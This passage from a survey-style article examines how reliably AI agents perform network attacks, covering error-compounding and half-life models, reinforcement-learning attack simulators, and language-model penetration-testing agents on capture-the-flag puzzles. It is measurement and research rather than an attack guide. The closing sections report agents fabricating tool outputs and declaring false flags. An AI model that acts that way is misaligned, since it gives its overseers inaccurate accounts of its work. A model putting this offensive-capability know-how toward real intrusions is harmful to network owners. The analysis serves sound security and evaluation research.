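This arithmetic is only an illustration and should not be read as a forecast for any real attack. It counts every failure as chance, but an attacker who fails because the weakness is absent needs to try a different route instead of repeating the same one.

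Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how many steps a model can complete at a chosen overall success rate *s*:

*H* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

A model that gets 95% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a chain of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy, the same chance extends to 69 steps, and at 99.9%, to 693. A gain that looks trivial on a single-step test can therefore multiply the length of attack a model can complete. The formula is only illustrative, since it assumes a constant error rate and no self-correction.

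### Do agents' errors compound in this way?

Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate was not constant in their own experiments. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but among those that answered without written reasoning, even the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted more mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect. An agent attacking a network also reads its own earlier output, so a wrong conclusion about one host could lead to more wrong conclusions, though adding numbers is very different from penetration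 testing.

By contrast, *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found that the pass rate on chains of 20 subtasks was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates for the separate subtasks. The paper tested 19 models on jobs that require a series of calls to simulated online services. The models passed 93% of individual subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains, or 61% counting the 8% of chain trials that no model passed.

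The design of the chains probably explains part of the difference. Few of the subtasks depended on one another, and successful runs on the longest chains typically needed only 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks, so agents could evidently skip some of the work. Real attackers look for shortcuts too, so counting the steps in a planned route may overestimate how many must succeed. Also, in 77% of the failed runs in the main comparison, the agent had brought the simulated services to the correct final state and failed only when reporting the answer, by which point a real intruder would already have done the damage.

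Correlation between steps can also make long chains succeed more often than the formula predicts. An agent that completes every step on 95% of networks and none on the other 5% has an average success rate of 95% per step. Its success rate over 32 steps is also 95%, compared with 19% for an agent with the same per-step rate but independent errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes outcomes as bimodal, meaning that a run tends either to go well or to derail completely. It treats independent compounding as a useful null model but not a confirmed law.

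How well agents notice and repair their mistakes remains uncertain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. These figures show how recovery fails, but they can't show how often, because the study included only failed runs. Another limitation is that a language model annotated the runs.

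*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that weak recovery makes long runs fail faster than a constant failure rate would predict, but weak recovery alone can't do this. Even if every error is fatal, the failure rate stays constant when errors are equally likely at every step. It rises only if errors become more frequent as the run goes on, as they did in the running-total experiment.

### A half-life for AI agents

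Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time instead of steps. In survival analysis, the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment for something that has lasted until now. Ord proposed that an AI agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute a human would need for the task. If *T* is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

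*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

Each additional half-life of task length halves the success rate. An agent with a half-life of four hours would complete 25% of eight-hour tasks and about 6% of sixteen-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that are about a third as long as its half-life (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 = 0.32). For 90% success the fraction is about a seventh, and for 99% about a seventieth. The model doesn't depend on how a task is divided into steps, which is useful for network attacks because one tester may count five steps where another counts one.

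The data come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared agents' success rates with the time people needed for the same tasks. The 170 tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to the predicted third, given the noise in the data. Across the models, however, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so assuming a constant failure rate seems to overestimate agents' success on short tasks.

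Ord presented the model as a simple starting point, without a formal statistical test, and noted that it did not fit people's results. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would predict 6% success on twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the curve may mix people of different ability.

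In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis after another researcher refitted the data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* = 0.6, the agent with a half-life of four hours would complete 20% of sixteen-hour tasks rather than 6%, but its 80% horizon would be 15% of the half-life. Estimates for very reliable performance are even less certain. The Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, and the data don't show which is right.

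A curve of this kind can fall even if agents do not become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half eight hours. The agent completes about 45% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, that success rate would imply about 4% on eight-hour tasks, but the agent completes 25%, because nearly all its successes are on the easier kind. The combined curve therefore appears to show a falling hazard, even though the hazard is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that neither kind of curve in use, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

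Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is as likely as completing a two-hour task once. If it falls, failure is less likely in the second hour of a long task than in the first hour of a new attempt, so two successes at one hour should be as likely as one success on a task of more than two hours. If it rises, the matching task should be shorter than two hours.

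Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data set, the hazard seemed to rise. In the newer data set, this result depended on how METR obtained the human times, and disappeared for tasks on which people had been timed. The test also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty. If long tasks are disproportionately hard for AI, the data would look the same as if agents made more errors late in a task. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

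For a network attack that takes humans four times as long as an agent's 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model gives a 6% success rate and the Weibull fit gives 20%. Both figures describe averages over METR's mix of tasks, so a particular network may be much easier or harder for an agent than the human time suggests.

### Does computational hardness protect a network?

Human intruders break into large networks without computing optimal policies, even though the theorems apply equally to the problem they face. This is evidence that a large network isn't protected from automated attackers just because nobody can compute the best attack on it.

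The computational hardness that protects a cipher has to hold for almost every randomly chosen key. PSPACE-completeness is a weaker guarantee, because it means only that some POMDPs are hard, and those may look nothing like an organisation's network. Planning was manageable on the industrial test network in the 2012 paper because firewalls separated the network's parts. This separation makes it harder for an intruder to move around, but it also divides the planning problem into smaller ones.

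An attacker rarely needs the best plan. An intruder who wants one file needs only one route that works, and even in the worst case in the 2012 comparison, the approximate plan kept about 86% of the value of the full solution. For some POMDPs, good approximations are also hard to find. But a defender who wanted to rely on this would have to show that it holds for their particular network, and none of the theorems establishes that.

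Attackers can also choose among targets. An attack that works 19% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once against ten organisations, if the outcomes are independent. They may not be, because an agent that lacks some necessary skill could fail at all ten for the same reason.

Missing information protects a network better than computational difficulty does. More computing power doesn't reveal what runs behind a firewall, so the attacker still has to spend time on scans and failed attempts. Extra barriers also help, but how much depends on the attacker's reliability. In the simple model of a chain, ten more necessary steps reduce the chance of success by 40% for an attacker who gets 95% of steps right, and by 10% for one who gets 99% right. If the first attacker notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, the reduction is about 2%. A barrier that also alerts the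 defenders is worth more, because the attacker may not get a second try.

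## Simulation experiments with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, which avoids having to compare all the possible plans for a network in advance. The agent attacks simulated networks thousands or millions of times and gradually becomes more likely to choose actions that have led to high rewards, but it is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

### Why researchers turned to trial and error

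Schwartz turned to reinforcement learning mainly because planning algorithms require estimates of how often each exploit works, and software changes too quickly for anyone to keep those estimates up to date. A reinforcement learning agent needs only a description of its situation, a list of actions and a reward.

Schwartz used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects the estimate:

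new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the situation it has reached, and α is a small fraction that sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 4, the reward is −1, and the highest estimate for any action in the new situation is 9. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (−1 + 9 − 4) = 4.4. The formula leaves out the transition probabilities, which the agent can do without because likely outcomes happen more often and so correct the estimate more often.

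Reinforcement learning takes a great many trials. Schwartz measured about four scans a second between two virtual machines, and a single exploit took three to five seconds. At those speeds, a million scans would take nearly three days and a million exploits about six weeks. Schwartz's simulator handled between 17,000 and 126,000 actions a second, depending on the size of the network.

Whoever builds the simulator still has to decide how often each exploit works. Schwartz used success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, based on published ratings of how complex common attacks are. So although the agent doesn't need a model of the network, it trains in a simulator that depends on one, and it learns any errors in that model.

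### Three simulators

Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati released NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, in 2019, and a lot of later work builds on it. The agent can't see what each machine runs or which traffic the firewalls allow, but it has the address of every host from the start, even in the partially observable mode, according to NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations*. NASim has no defender, and the agent can't steal passwords.

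CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft announced in *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), starts after an attacker has broken into one machine. The attacker tries to spread through the network without being able to see the rest of it in advance. It can find and use login details, but the simulator leaves out the details of network traffic. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft took a lesson from video games to secure PCs with AI*, Microsoft called the simulation "simplistic" and said nobody could apply such an abstract model directly to real systems, which limits misuse.

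Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group built CybORG for both attackers and defenders. Each agent receives only the information its tools could plausibly collect, and the reported result of an action may be "unknown" (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, *CybORG*, 2021). *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions to train defenders, which are based on CybORG. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) reports that CybORG lacks many of the actions open to real defenders.

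### The first learners

Schwartz's experiments, published with Kurniawati in 2019, are now mainly of historical interest. The main tests used three networks, each with 16 machines, five kinds of exploitable service and two sensitive machines worth 10 points each. An attacker had to compromise at least three machines to reach both sensitive ones. The agent knew the network layout, and the simulator kept a record of everything the agent's scans had found.

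Schwartz compared three learners, each trained for two minutes on a laptop. Two kept their estimates in a table, and the third used a neural network, which can also produce estimates for situations it hasn't met. All three found near-optimal attacks. Each service on each machine could be present, absent or unknown to the agent, which gives about 3⁸⁰, or 10³⁸, states of knowledge, but a learner needs good estimates only for the few states along a good route.

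Reaching the targets was not very difficult. An agent that chose actions at random reached them within 500 steps in 40%, 53% and 97% of runs on the three networks. But the agent was very inefficient. Each action deducted one point, and the random agent's best run scored −49, while the learners' best runs scored 15 to 17.

The highest possible score was 20 − 3 = 17, for three successful exploits and no scans, and two of the learners reached it on one network. They could skip the scans because the network was the same every time, and with enough practice they had learned which exploit worked on which machine. A tester on an unfamiliar network would not have this knowledge.

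Schwartz also varied the number of machines in the network from 3 to 43. The performance of the neural network and one of the tables declined rapidly above 18 machines. The other table did well up to 33 machines but was worse than random at 43. When Schwartz kept the network at 18 machines and increased the number of exploitable services to as many as 51, the neural network did little better than random, while the better table still solved nearly every network. Schwartz points out that longer training would probably have raised these limits.

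### An agent that forgets its scans

Many later researchers simplified the problem further by letting the agent see the full state of the network. Simon and colleagues instead gave the agent only a partial view. In their simulator, each episode (one attack from start to finish) takes place on a newly generated network of five to eight hosts. Each host has one of two operating systems and runs a selection from two services and two other processes. For each host, the agent has four scans, four exploits and four ways of raising its privileges, which makes 12 × 8 = 96 actions across eight hosts. An exploit that matches the host's software works 90% of the time, and any other exploit always fails. Scans always return correct results.

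The researchers also made each observation last only one step. If the agent scans one host and then another, the second result replaces the first. A zero in an observation may mean either that a host lacks a service or that the agent hasn't looked.

The experiments compared five agent designs, all using the same learning algorithm and tuned with the same effort. The first had no memory. The second received its last few observations stacked together. The third used a recurrent neural network, which carries a compressed summary of the past from step to step. The fourth used a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, which can refer back to individual earlier observations. The fifth kept a running record of everything it had seen in a table with a row for each host. An entry in the table changed from 0 to 1 when a scan found something and never changed back.

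| Memory | Steps until learning levelled off | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | Spread its choices fairly evenly over all types of action and needed far more steps per attack |
| Last few observations | 4 million | Scanned a little, tried exploits in turn, but chose how to raise privileges from what it had found |
| Recurrent network | 4 million | Scanned, but needed almost twice as many steps as the best designs |
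| Transformer | 2 million | Did not scan; tried every exploit in turn, then every way of raising privileges |
| Running record | 1 million | Scanned the most, then chose a matching attack, with few wasted actions |

The running record also led to the highest rewards, but the stacked observations and the transformer came fairly close. All three designs finished an attack in 15 to 20 steps on average, with total rewards between about 140 and 180. Simon and colleagues discovered how different the policies were only by examining individual actions.

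Brute force did so well partly because there were only four exploits to try. Suppose that exactly one of them works on a host, each is equally likely to be the right one, and no attempt fails by chance. The simulator deducts 3 points for each exploit attempt and 1 for each scan. Trying the exploits in turn takes 2.5 attempts on average and loses 7.5 points, while two scans followed by the right exploit lose 5. Scanning is therefore better by only 2.5 points, which is small compared with the 100 points for each sensitive host. With 100 possible exploits, trying them in turn would lose about 150 points on average, and an agent that didn't scan would do very badly.

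### What the running record adds

All five designs faced the same kind of network and had the same actions, so the differences in their results come from how they handled past observations. The comparison is therefore one of the clearest measurements of how much hidden information hinders an automated attacker. An agent without memory kept losing what it learned from scanning, so it had little reason to scan. An agent that kept a simple record of past observations learned a sensible policy four times as fast as one with a recurrent network.

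The record is much simpler than the belief in a POMDP because it contains no probabilities. It works here because a host's software doesn't change during an episode, so anything the agent has found remains true, and because the simulator's scans are never wrong. With the scanner in the earlier example, the agent would wrongly record 20% of sound hosts as weak after a single scan of each, and those errors would stay in the record for the rest of the attack.

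The record's designers knew about these features, whereas the recurrent network and the transformer had to learn what to remember. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against learned memory in general. Simon and colleagues accept that a handmade record could become brittle if hosts shut down or firewall rules change during an attack. Learned memory can also help when added to a record. In *NASimJax*, which tests larger computer networks, agents with both usually solved more networks than agents with only the record.

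### Memorising the network

An agent overfits when it learns the details of its training examples instead of something that also applies to new ones. To measure this, Simon and colleagues trained two sets of agents, both using the design with the running record. One set practised repeatedly on the same four networks, and the other on a new network every time.

The agents trained on four fixed networks learned faster and scored higher in training, with an average reward of 195, but failed badly on 100 new networks. The agents trained on changing networks scored 167 both in training and on new networks. On a fixed network, scanning a given host always produces the same result, so an agent can memorise a sequence of actions without learning to use what it finds. A high training score can therefore be a sign of memorisation. Schwartz's learners, which achieved a perfect score without scanning,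 had probably memorised their network too.

Generating new networks doesn't completely prevent this, because the generator introduces patterns of its own. Four of the five designs did best on networks with exactly seven hosts. Simon and colleagues attribute this to their program always placing the seventh host in a predictable position, which agents could learn to prioritize. This pattern exists only in the simulator, though real office networks have regularities too.

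### Transfer to new networks

In *NASimEmu*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) objected to the common practice of training and testing an agent on the same network and measuring how quickly it learned the best route. They instead trained agents on some network layouts and tested them on others that differed in both structure and size.

The researchers compared two designs. The more common one gave each host a fixed place in the input, so what it learned about the host in position three didn't apply to the host in position seven. The alternative processed every host with the same small function, so it could handle any number of hosts in any order. The two did about equally well on the layouts they had trained on, but the alternative did better on new layouts, even though it had only about 4,700 parameters compared with 77,000 for the common design. How well an agent transfers what it has learned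 therefore depends partly on whether its design treats hosts as interchangeable. The researchers describe this as initial evidence. Neither design could decide when to stop an attack.

Agents still have difficulty with larger networks. The *NASimJax* simulator runs up to 4 million steps a second, about 80 times as fast as NASim, which made it practical to train agents on networks of 16, 26 and 40 hosts. After a billion steps, agents trained with a standard learning algorithm solved about 15% of new 40-host networks, and those trained with an alternative solved about 37%. The developers didn't consider either group to have learned a meaningful policy.

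The choice of training networks made a large difference, so those figures are not an upper limit. On 26-host networks, agents trained on random, densely connected networks solved between 19% and 29% of test networks on average. Agents with a learned memory solved more than 90% after training on equally dense networks, using methods that repeated the networks from which they still had most to learn. On 40-host networks, the best result with such methods was about 72%. Training on sparsely connected networks worked better still, even when the test networks were dense, apparently because the agents met short attacks before long ones.

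These tests changed only how densely the parts of a network were connected, and kept the number of hosts and the frequency of weaknesses the same. The program also removed exploits that didn't fit a host's software from the agent's choices. If it based this on the host's true configuration rather than on what the agent had already found, the agent received some of the hidden information without having to discover it.

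Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, tested whether an agent trained in one simulator could work in two others without further training. They wrote a translation layer that describes each host by how far the attack on it has progressed. In some tests they added a neural network trained to make observations from different simulators look alike.

In the simulator most like the original, the agent won 13.5% of episodes without translation, 47.4% with the translation layer, and 45.2% with both the layer and a neural network. In CyberBattleSim, which is less similar, it won none of 20 episodes with the layer alone and all 20 with both, so the network matters when simulators differ a lot. Adding the network also lowered the agent's win rate in the original simulator from 99.1% to 60.5%, without raising it in the similar one. This is why the drop in performance between those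 two simulators shrank from about 52 percentage points to 15, which Saika and colleagues present as a benefit of the network.

### Transfer to emulated machines

An emulated network runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, so an agent trained only in simulation first encounters real software there. Standen and colleagues tested this transfer with a very small network, in which the attacker had to get through one machine to take control of another. All 21 separately trained agents learned to do this in simulation. Each then made ten attempts on virtual machines, and 139 of the 210 attempts (66%) succeeded.

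The average success rate was 66%, but almost half of the agents succeeded every time and four never did. Without those four, the rate was 82%. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because an agent with a 66% success rate would almost never fail ten times in a row. The agents had evidently learned different things in the same simulator, and their simulation results couldn't be used to tell which of them would fail. Standen and colleagues traced one failure to a detail that appeared in the simulator's observations but not in those from the real software. The agent had probably come to rely on that detail, and it skipped a necessary step.

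Janisch and colleagues report that CybORG's developers never published the emulator and later stopped working on it. They built their own emulator and ran one agent on an emulated network of ten machines, including the router and the attacker's own computer. The agent gained full control of a sensitive host within 17 steps. It had trained on similar layouts, but not on this exact network.

During that run, some actions failed because of unreliable connections or for no obvious reason, and the agent recovered by repeating them. A failure left its observation unchanged, and it tended to choose the same action in the same situation. If a hidden cause such as a security update had blocked an attack, the agent could have kept repeating it. It couldn't have learned to avoid this in the simulator, where an exploit is assumed to work whenever the matching service is running. Janisch and colleagues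 conclude that the experiment verifies the realism of their simulator, but a single run on machines set up with known weaknesses is limited evidence for that.

The Canadian defence researchers behind *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Li, El Rami and colleagues, 2023) took a different approach and generated a simulator from recordings of an emulated network. It counts how often each observation followed each action:

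*P*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*) = (times that *a* after *o* led to *o*′) ÷ (times the agent took *a* after *o*)

Training directly on the emulated network took 7 to 20 days. In the generated simulator, agents learned the best policy in 6 to 26 minutes on average, and they could then carry it out on the emulated network. At first this saved little time overall, because collecting enough recordings took about as long as training directly. Ten days of random actions weren't enough. Li and colleagues reduced the total to about 37 hours by alternating between the two environments.

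This largely solves the problem of an inaccurate simulator, but only for the network that supplied the recordings. That might be useful to an owner who wants to test the same network repeatedly. An intruder would first have to spend days attacking the target to collect the data, and the resulting policy could be as specialised as those that failed when Simon and colleagues tried them on new networks.

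Three years later, there is hardly any more evidence from emulated machines. Saika and colleagues compared their translated agents with one that had been run on emulated machines, but only by how often each type of action occurred in successful attacks. On a measure of difference where zero means identical proportions, the translated agents scored 0.085 and 0.087, and an untranslated agent that never won scored 0.111. This is weak evidence that the translated agents would succeed, because an agent can use the right mixture of actions in the wrong order or against the wrong hosts. They leave a full test on emulated machines to future work.

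### How far the simulated networks resemble real ones

The agent in Simon and colleagues' main experiment had a fixed list of only eight ready-made attacks for each host, far fewer than the commercial planning tool described earlier. Using so few services and exploits helps isolate the effect of memory, but the experiment provides little evidence about how an agent would handle the variety of software in a real organisation.

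The generators in Simon and colleagues' work and in *NASimJax* also guarantee that every network is solvable. An agent therefore never has to recognize a hopeless attack, although giving up at the right time was an important part of the policies that Sarraute and colleagues calculated. NASimEmu includes unsolvable networks, but in the experiments its agents simply stopped after 20 steps.

Some simplifications make the attacker's task harder than it would be in practice. In the networks used for its experiments, NASimEmu sets up each host independently, so the agent can't use what it learns about one host to predict the others. Attackers in NASimEmu also can't reuse passwords, although real intruders often do. There is no general reason to expect these errors to cancel out those that make the task too easy, such as the lack of defenders.

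*Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026) generates networks from data on how common different weaknesses are on real systems connected to the internet, which should produce more plausible combinations of weaknesses. But only a test on real machines can establish that an attack that works in the simulator would also work on the corresponding software.

The poor results on large networks are also only weak evidence that such networks are safe from automated attack. These agents start with no knowledge of computers and have to discover by trial and error that a scan is useful, or that an exploit for one operating system won't work on another. An attacker who already knows this doesn't need a billion practice steps and might succeed on a 40-host network where these agents fail.

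## Laboratory tests of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs tools in a loop and reads their output before choosing the next action. Its training text includes manuals, source code and reports of past attacks, so it starts with knowledge of computers that the simulated agents lacked. Researchers test these agents on real software, mostly with capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles that the agent solves by finding a hidden string called a flag.

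### History in place of a belief

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, describe the agent's loop in terms close to those of a POMDP. The agent takes an action, receives an observation, updates its internal state and chooses the next action according to its policy. The internal state is text: the instructions, followed by a record of the agent's reasoning, its actions and the output of its tools. If *g* is the written task and *h* is the record so far, the policy is

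π(*a* | *g*, *h*), with *h* = (*a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, …, *o*ₜ),

leaving out the agent's reasoning. Because the policy uses the history directly, it doesn't need a separate belief.

| Part of a POMDP | Counterpart in a language-model agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The text of the history so far | Contains no explicit probabilities |
| Initial belief *b*₀ | What the model learned in training, plus the task description | Nobody can inspect it directly |
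| Actions | Any command or program the model can write | No fixed list |
| Observations | The output of tools, as text | May reach the model in shortened form |
| Policy | The model's choice of what to write next | Nobody has calculated it from the rewards |
| Rewards | The goal stated in the instructions | Usually no stated cost for time or for the risk of detection |

The analogy fails mainly at the belief. The agent keeps no list of possible configurations, and its choices need not agree with Bayes' rule. In the earlier example with two exploits, exploit A's failure reduced B's chance of success from 20% to 5%, because one protection mechanism could block both. A language-model agent would have A's failure in its record, but it would become less willing to try B only if the model inferred from the record that B was now less likely to work. The model may write that the host is "probably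 patched", but nobody can tell from this phrase whether it will act as if the probability were 60% or 95%.

The record may also be incomplete. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, often has to cut or summarise older parts. In a POMDP, an old observation continues to affect the belief even after the agent has discarded it, whereas an observation that drops out of a language-model agent's text has no further effect unless a summary or later remark preserves it. The simulator agents with learned memory faced a similar problem because they had to learn what to retain.

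The record that a language-model agent reads also mixes tool output with the agent's own earlier conclusions, whereas observations in a POMDP come only from the environment. If the agent wrongly concludes that a host is secure, that conclusion stays in the record and can influence later choices much as a scan result would.

The open set of actions removes one of the main restrictions on the planners described earlier, which could use only attacks that somebody had specified beforehand. In the *AgentCyberRange* tests (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made attack on one host and failed, but in another run it wrote its own and succeeded. It also found a previously unknown vulnerability in a widely used program. The disadvantage is that the agent has no complete list of options to compare, so it considers only the actions the model generates at that moment.

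### Scores in four studies

Four studies published in 2026 measured how much these agents can do and examined why they fail. In February, Deng, Liu and colleagues surveyed 28 systems and tested five of them (*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*). In April, Peng, Li and colleagues compared 13 open-source systems and two general-purpose coding agents (*Hackers or Hallucinators?*). More than 15 people spent over four months reading the logs. In May, Bouchari and colleagues re-examined earlier claims that agents perform almost as well as people. In September, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues compared an older and a newer version of the same research system (*Big Enough to Break Out*).

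| Study | Targets | Models | Runs per task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 104 web puzzles, 13 single machines, a network of five hosts | GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | Best of three | With GPT-5: 40–49% of puzzles, 4–8 machines, 1–2 hosts |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 of the same puzzles | DeepSeek V3.2 for all systems; four other models for comparison | Two | With DeepSeek V3.2: 18 to 88 points out of a possible 130 |
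| Bouchari and colleagues | 30 of the same puzzles | GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Three, or one for the general-purpose agent | 9 puzzles with GPT-4.1, 19 in every set-up with a newer model |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Three public practice machines | Kimi K2.5 (older system), Claude Opus 4.8 (newer system) | One to five | Older system solved one machine, newer system all three |

Scores fell as the targets became more like networks. With GPT-5, the five systems in the February study solved nearly half of the web puzzles, which typically need one to three steps. None took over more than two of the five hosts on the network, where a successful attack needs five to ten steps. Deng and colleagues also built their own system and tested it with newer models. It solved up to 91% of the puzzles (89% on average over three trials) and 12 of the 13 machines, and took over four of the five hosts.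 With the same models, the best of the older systems solved 61% of the puzzles and nine machines, and took over two hosts.

The choice of model made a large difference. Bouchari and colleagues' simplest set-up solved 9 puzzles with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues argue that better models also make the differences between systems less important, because much of the engineering compensated for weaknesses that the models no longer have. On the web puzzles, the gap between the best and worst of the five systems shrank from 44% of the lower score with GPT-4o to 22.5% with GPT-5, though in percentage points it fell only from 12 to 9.

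All of the stronger set-ups in the May study solved 19 of 30 puzzles, but the tie is partly due to how the researchers counted successes. Their own three set-ups with GPT-5 had three attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had only one attempt at each. It succeeded in 63% of its attempts, against 50%, 56% and 59% for the other three. Claude Code also used a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the set-up.

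### Losing track of findings

Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs, 40 from each of the five systems. Two researchers classified the failures separately and then settled their disagreements. In 42% of the runs, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool or some piece of knowledge, used a tool incorrectly, or misread its output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but used it incorrectly.

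The most common failure in this second group, at 18% of all failed runs, was forgetting, in which information dropped out of the text the agent based its choices on. For instance, an agent found login details early on but no longer had them when it needed them. In another 12% of failed runs, the agent completed separate stages of an attack but didn't join them together. Deng and colleagues attribute this partly to information lost between stages, so memory could account for between 18% and 30% of the failures.

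Peng and colleagues found memory to be the main difference between strong and weak systems. When one of the weaker systems shortened its record, it passed only the ten most recent messages to the model, and the agent went back to things it had already tried. Storing information was not enough either, because a note affects the agent's policy only if the agent reads it. In another system, the agent often wrote notes to itself, but the researchers found only two runs in which it read them. In one run it read them while writing its final summary, and in the other they led it to repeat a fruitless line of attack.

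### Acting on things never observed

In some runs the agent believed something its observations didn't support. Peng and colleagues found many false flags, where the agent or its harness mistook some other text for the hidden string and ended the run. On one puzzle, agents in three systems decoded a string from the home page into a joke about amateur hackers and took the joke for the flag. The paper's introduction reports eight affected systems, but its detailed list has only six, with 28 system-and-puzzle combinations between them. Stronger models had the problem too, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each producing a false flag on the same puzzle.

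In most of these cases, the agent updated its belief too far. It treated a readable string in roughly the right format as certain to be the flag, but web pages contain many such strings, so finding one should raise the probability only a little. A few cases had nothing to do with the model's judgement, because the harness searched the agent's output for anything that looked like a flag and stopped the run when it found a placeholder.

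An agent can also invent the observation itself. Peng and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model sometimes wrote an action and then its result, without waiting for the tool to run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this happened in up to 38.4% of runs on one older set of puzzles. A POMDP has no equivalent error, because its agent can't produce its own observations.

The opposite error is to miss something that the observations support. In the May study, the best of the researchers' own set-ups had a separate planning stage, so they could check whether it had identified the right kind of weakness before attacking. It identified the right kind on 23 of the 30 puzzles and solved 19 of those. On the other seven, neither this set-up nor Claude Code formed the right hypothesis. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognising the weakness is the main bottleneck. Agents did especially badly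 where the flaw lay in the application's own rules, such as the order in which users must complete steps, because they searched for standard technical faults instead of working out how the application should behave.

The fixed models have a similar restriction, in that a configuration that starts with zero probability always stays at zero. A language-model agent can in principle generate a new possibility at any time, but it apparently didn't on those seven puzzles.

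### Staying on a dead path

Deng and colleagues attributed 16% of the failures they classified to premature commitment, in which an agent picked one line of attack early and continued with it without exploring easier alternatives. On one machine, an older system made 47 unsuccessful attempts to crack a password and never considered the approach that would have worked. Across the 13 machines, that system took an average of 12.4 steps before changing direction.

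The simulated agent in Janisch and colleagues' experiment repeated failed actions, but a failure left its observation unchanged. A language-model agent has each failure in its record, at least until the harness removes it. If it still repeats a failed action, it has either failed to lower its estimate of success (a failure of belief) or failed to compare the action with its other options (a failure of planning). It is rarely clear from the logs which of these happened, because the agent doesn't state the probability of success or the drawbacks it assigns to each action.

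Deng and colleagues favour an explanation that has more to do with planning. They argue that agents can't judge during an attack whether a path needs three more steps or thirty. In the notation used earlier, such an agent has no usable estimate of *Q*(*b*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking an action. It may therefore choose a bad action even when it is right about what is on the host.

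The same gap could explain why some agents gathered information indefinitely, which accounted for another 12% of the failures. Bouchari and colleagues saw a milder form of this even in a successful run, where an agent confirmed a usable weakness but made several unrelated guesses before returning to it. In a failed run, an agent found a way past a filter, then spent most of its remaining steps searching image files for the flag. It had the relevant finding in its record and had interpreted it correctly, so the failure was in its planning.

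### Stopping too early

Some agents stopped long before they had to. In one of the systems that Peng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 almost never used all 100 rounds it was allowed, and on some puzzles it stopped after about 20. The harness was partly responsible, because it ended the run whenever the model replied without using a tool, though the model may have been pausing to review its progress.

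Sarraute and colleagues calculated that giving up can be the best policy when the drawbacks of every remaining attempt outweigh its expected benefit. The laboratory tests can't show whether language-model agents make this judgement well. Every puzzle has a solution and a failed attempt usually has no penalty, so stopping early is never better than continuing until the limit. An agent that is good at judging when to abandon a real target could therefore score lower than one that never gives up.

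### Is memory or planning the limit?

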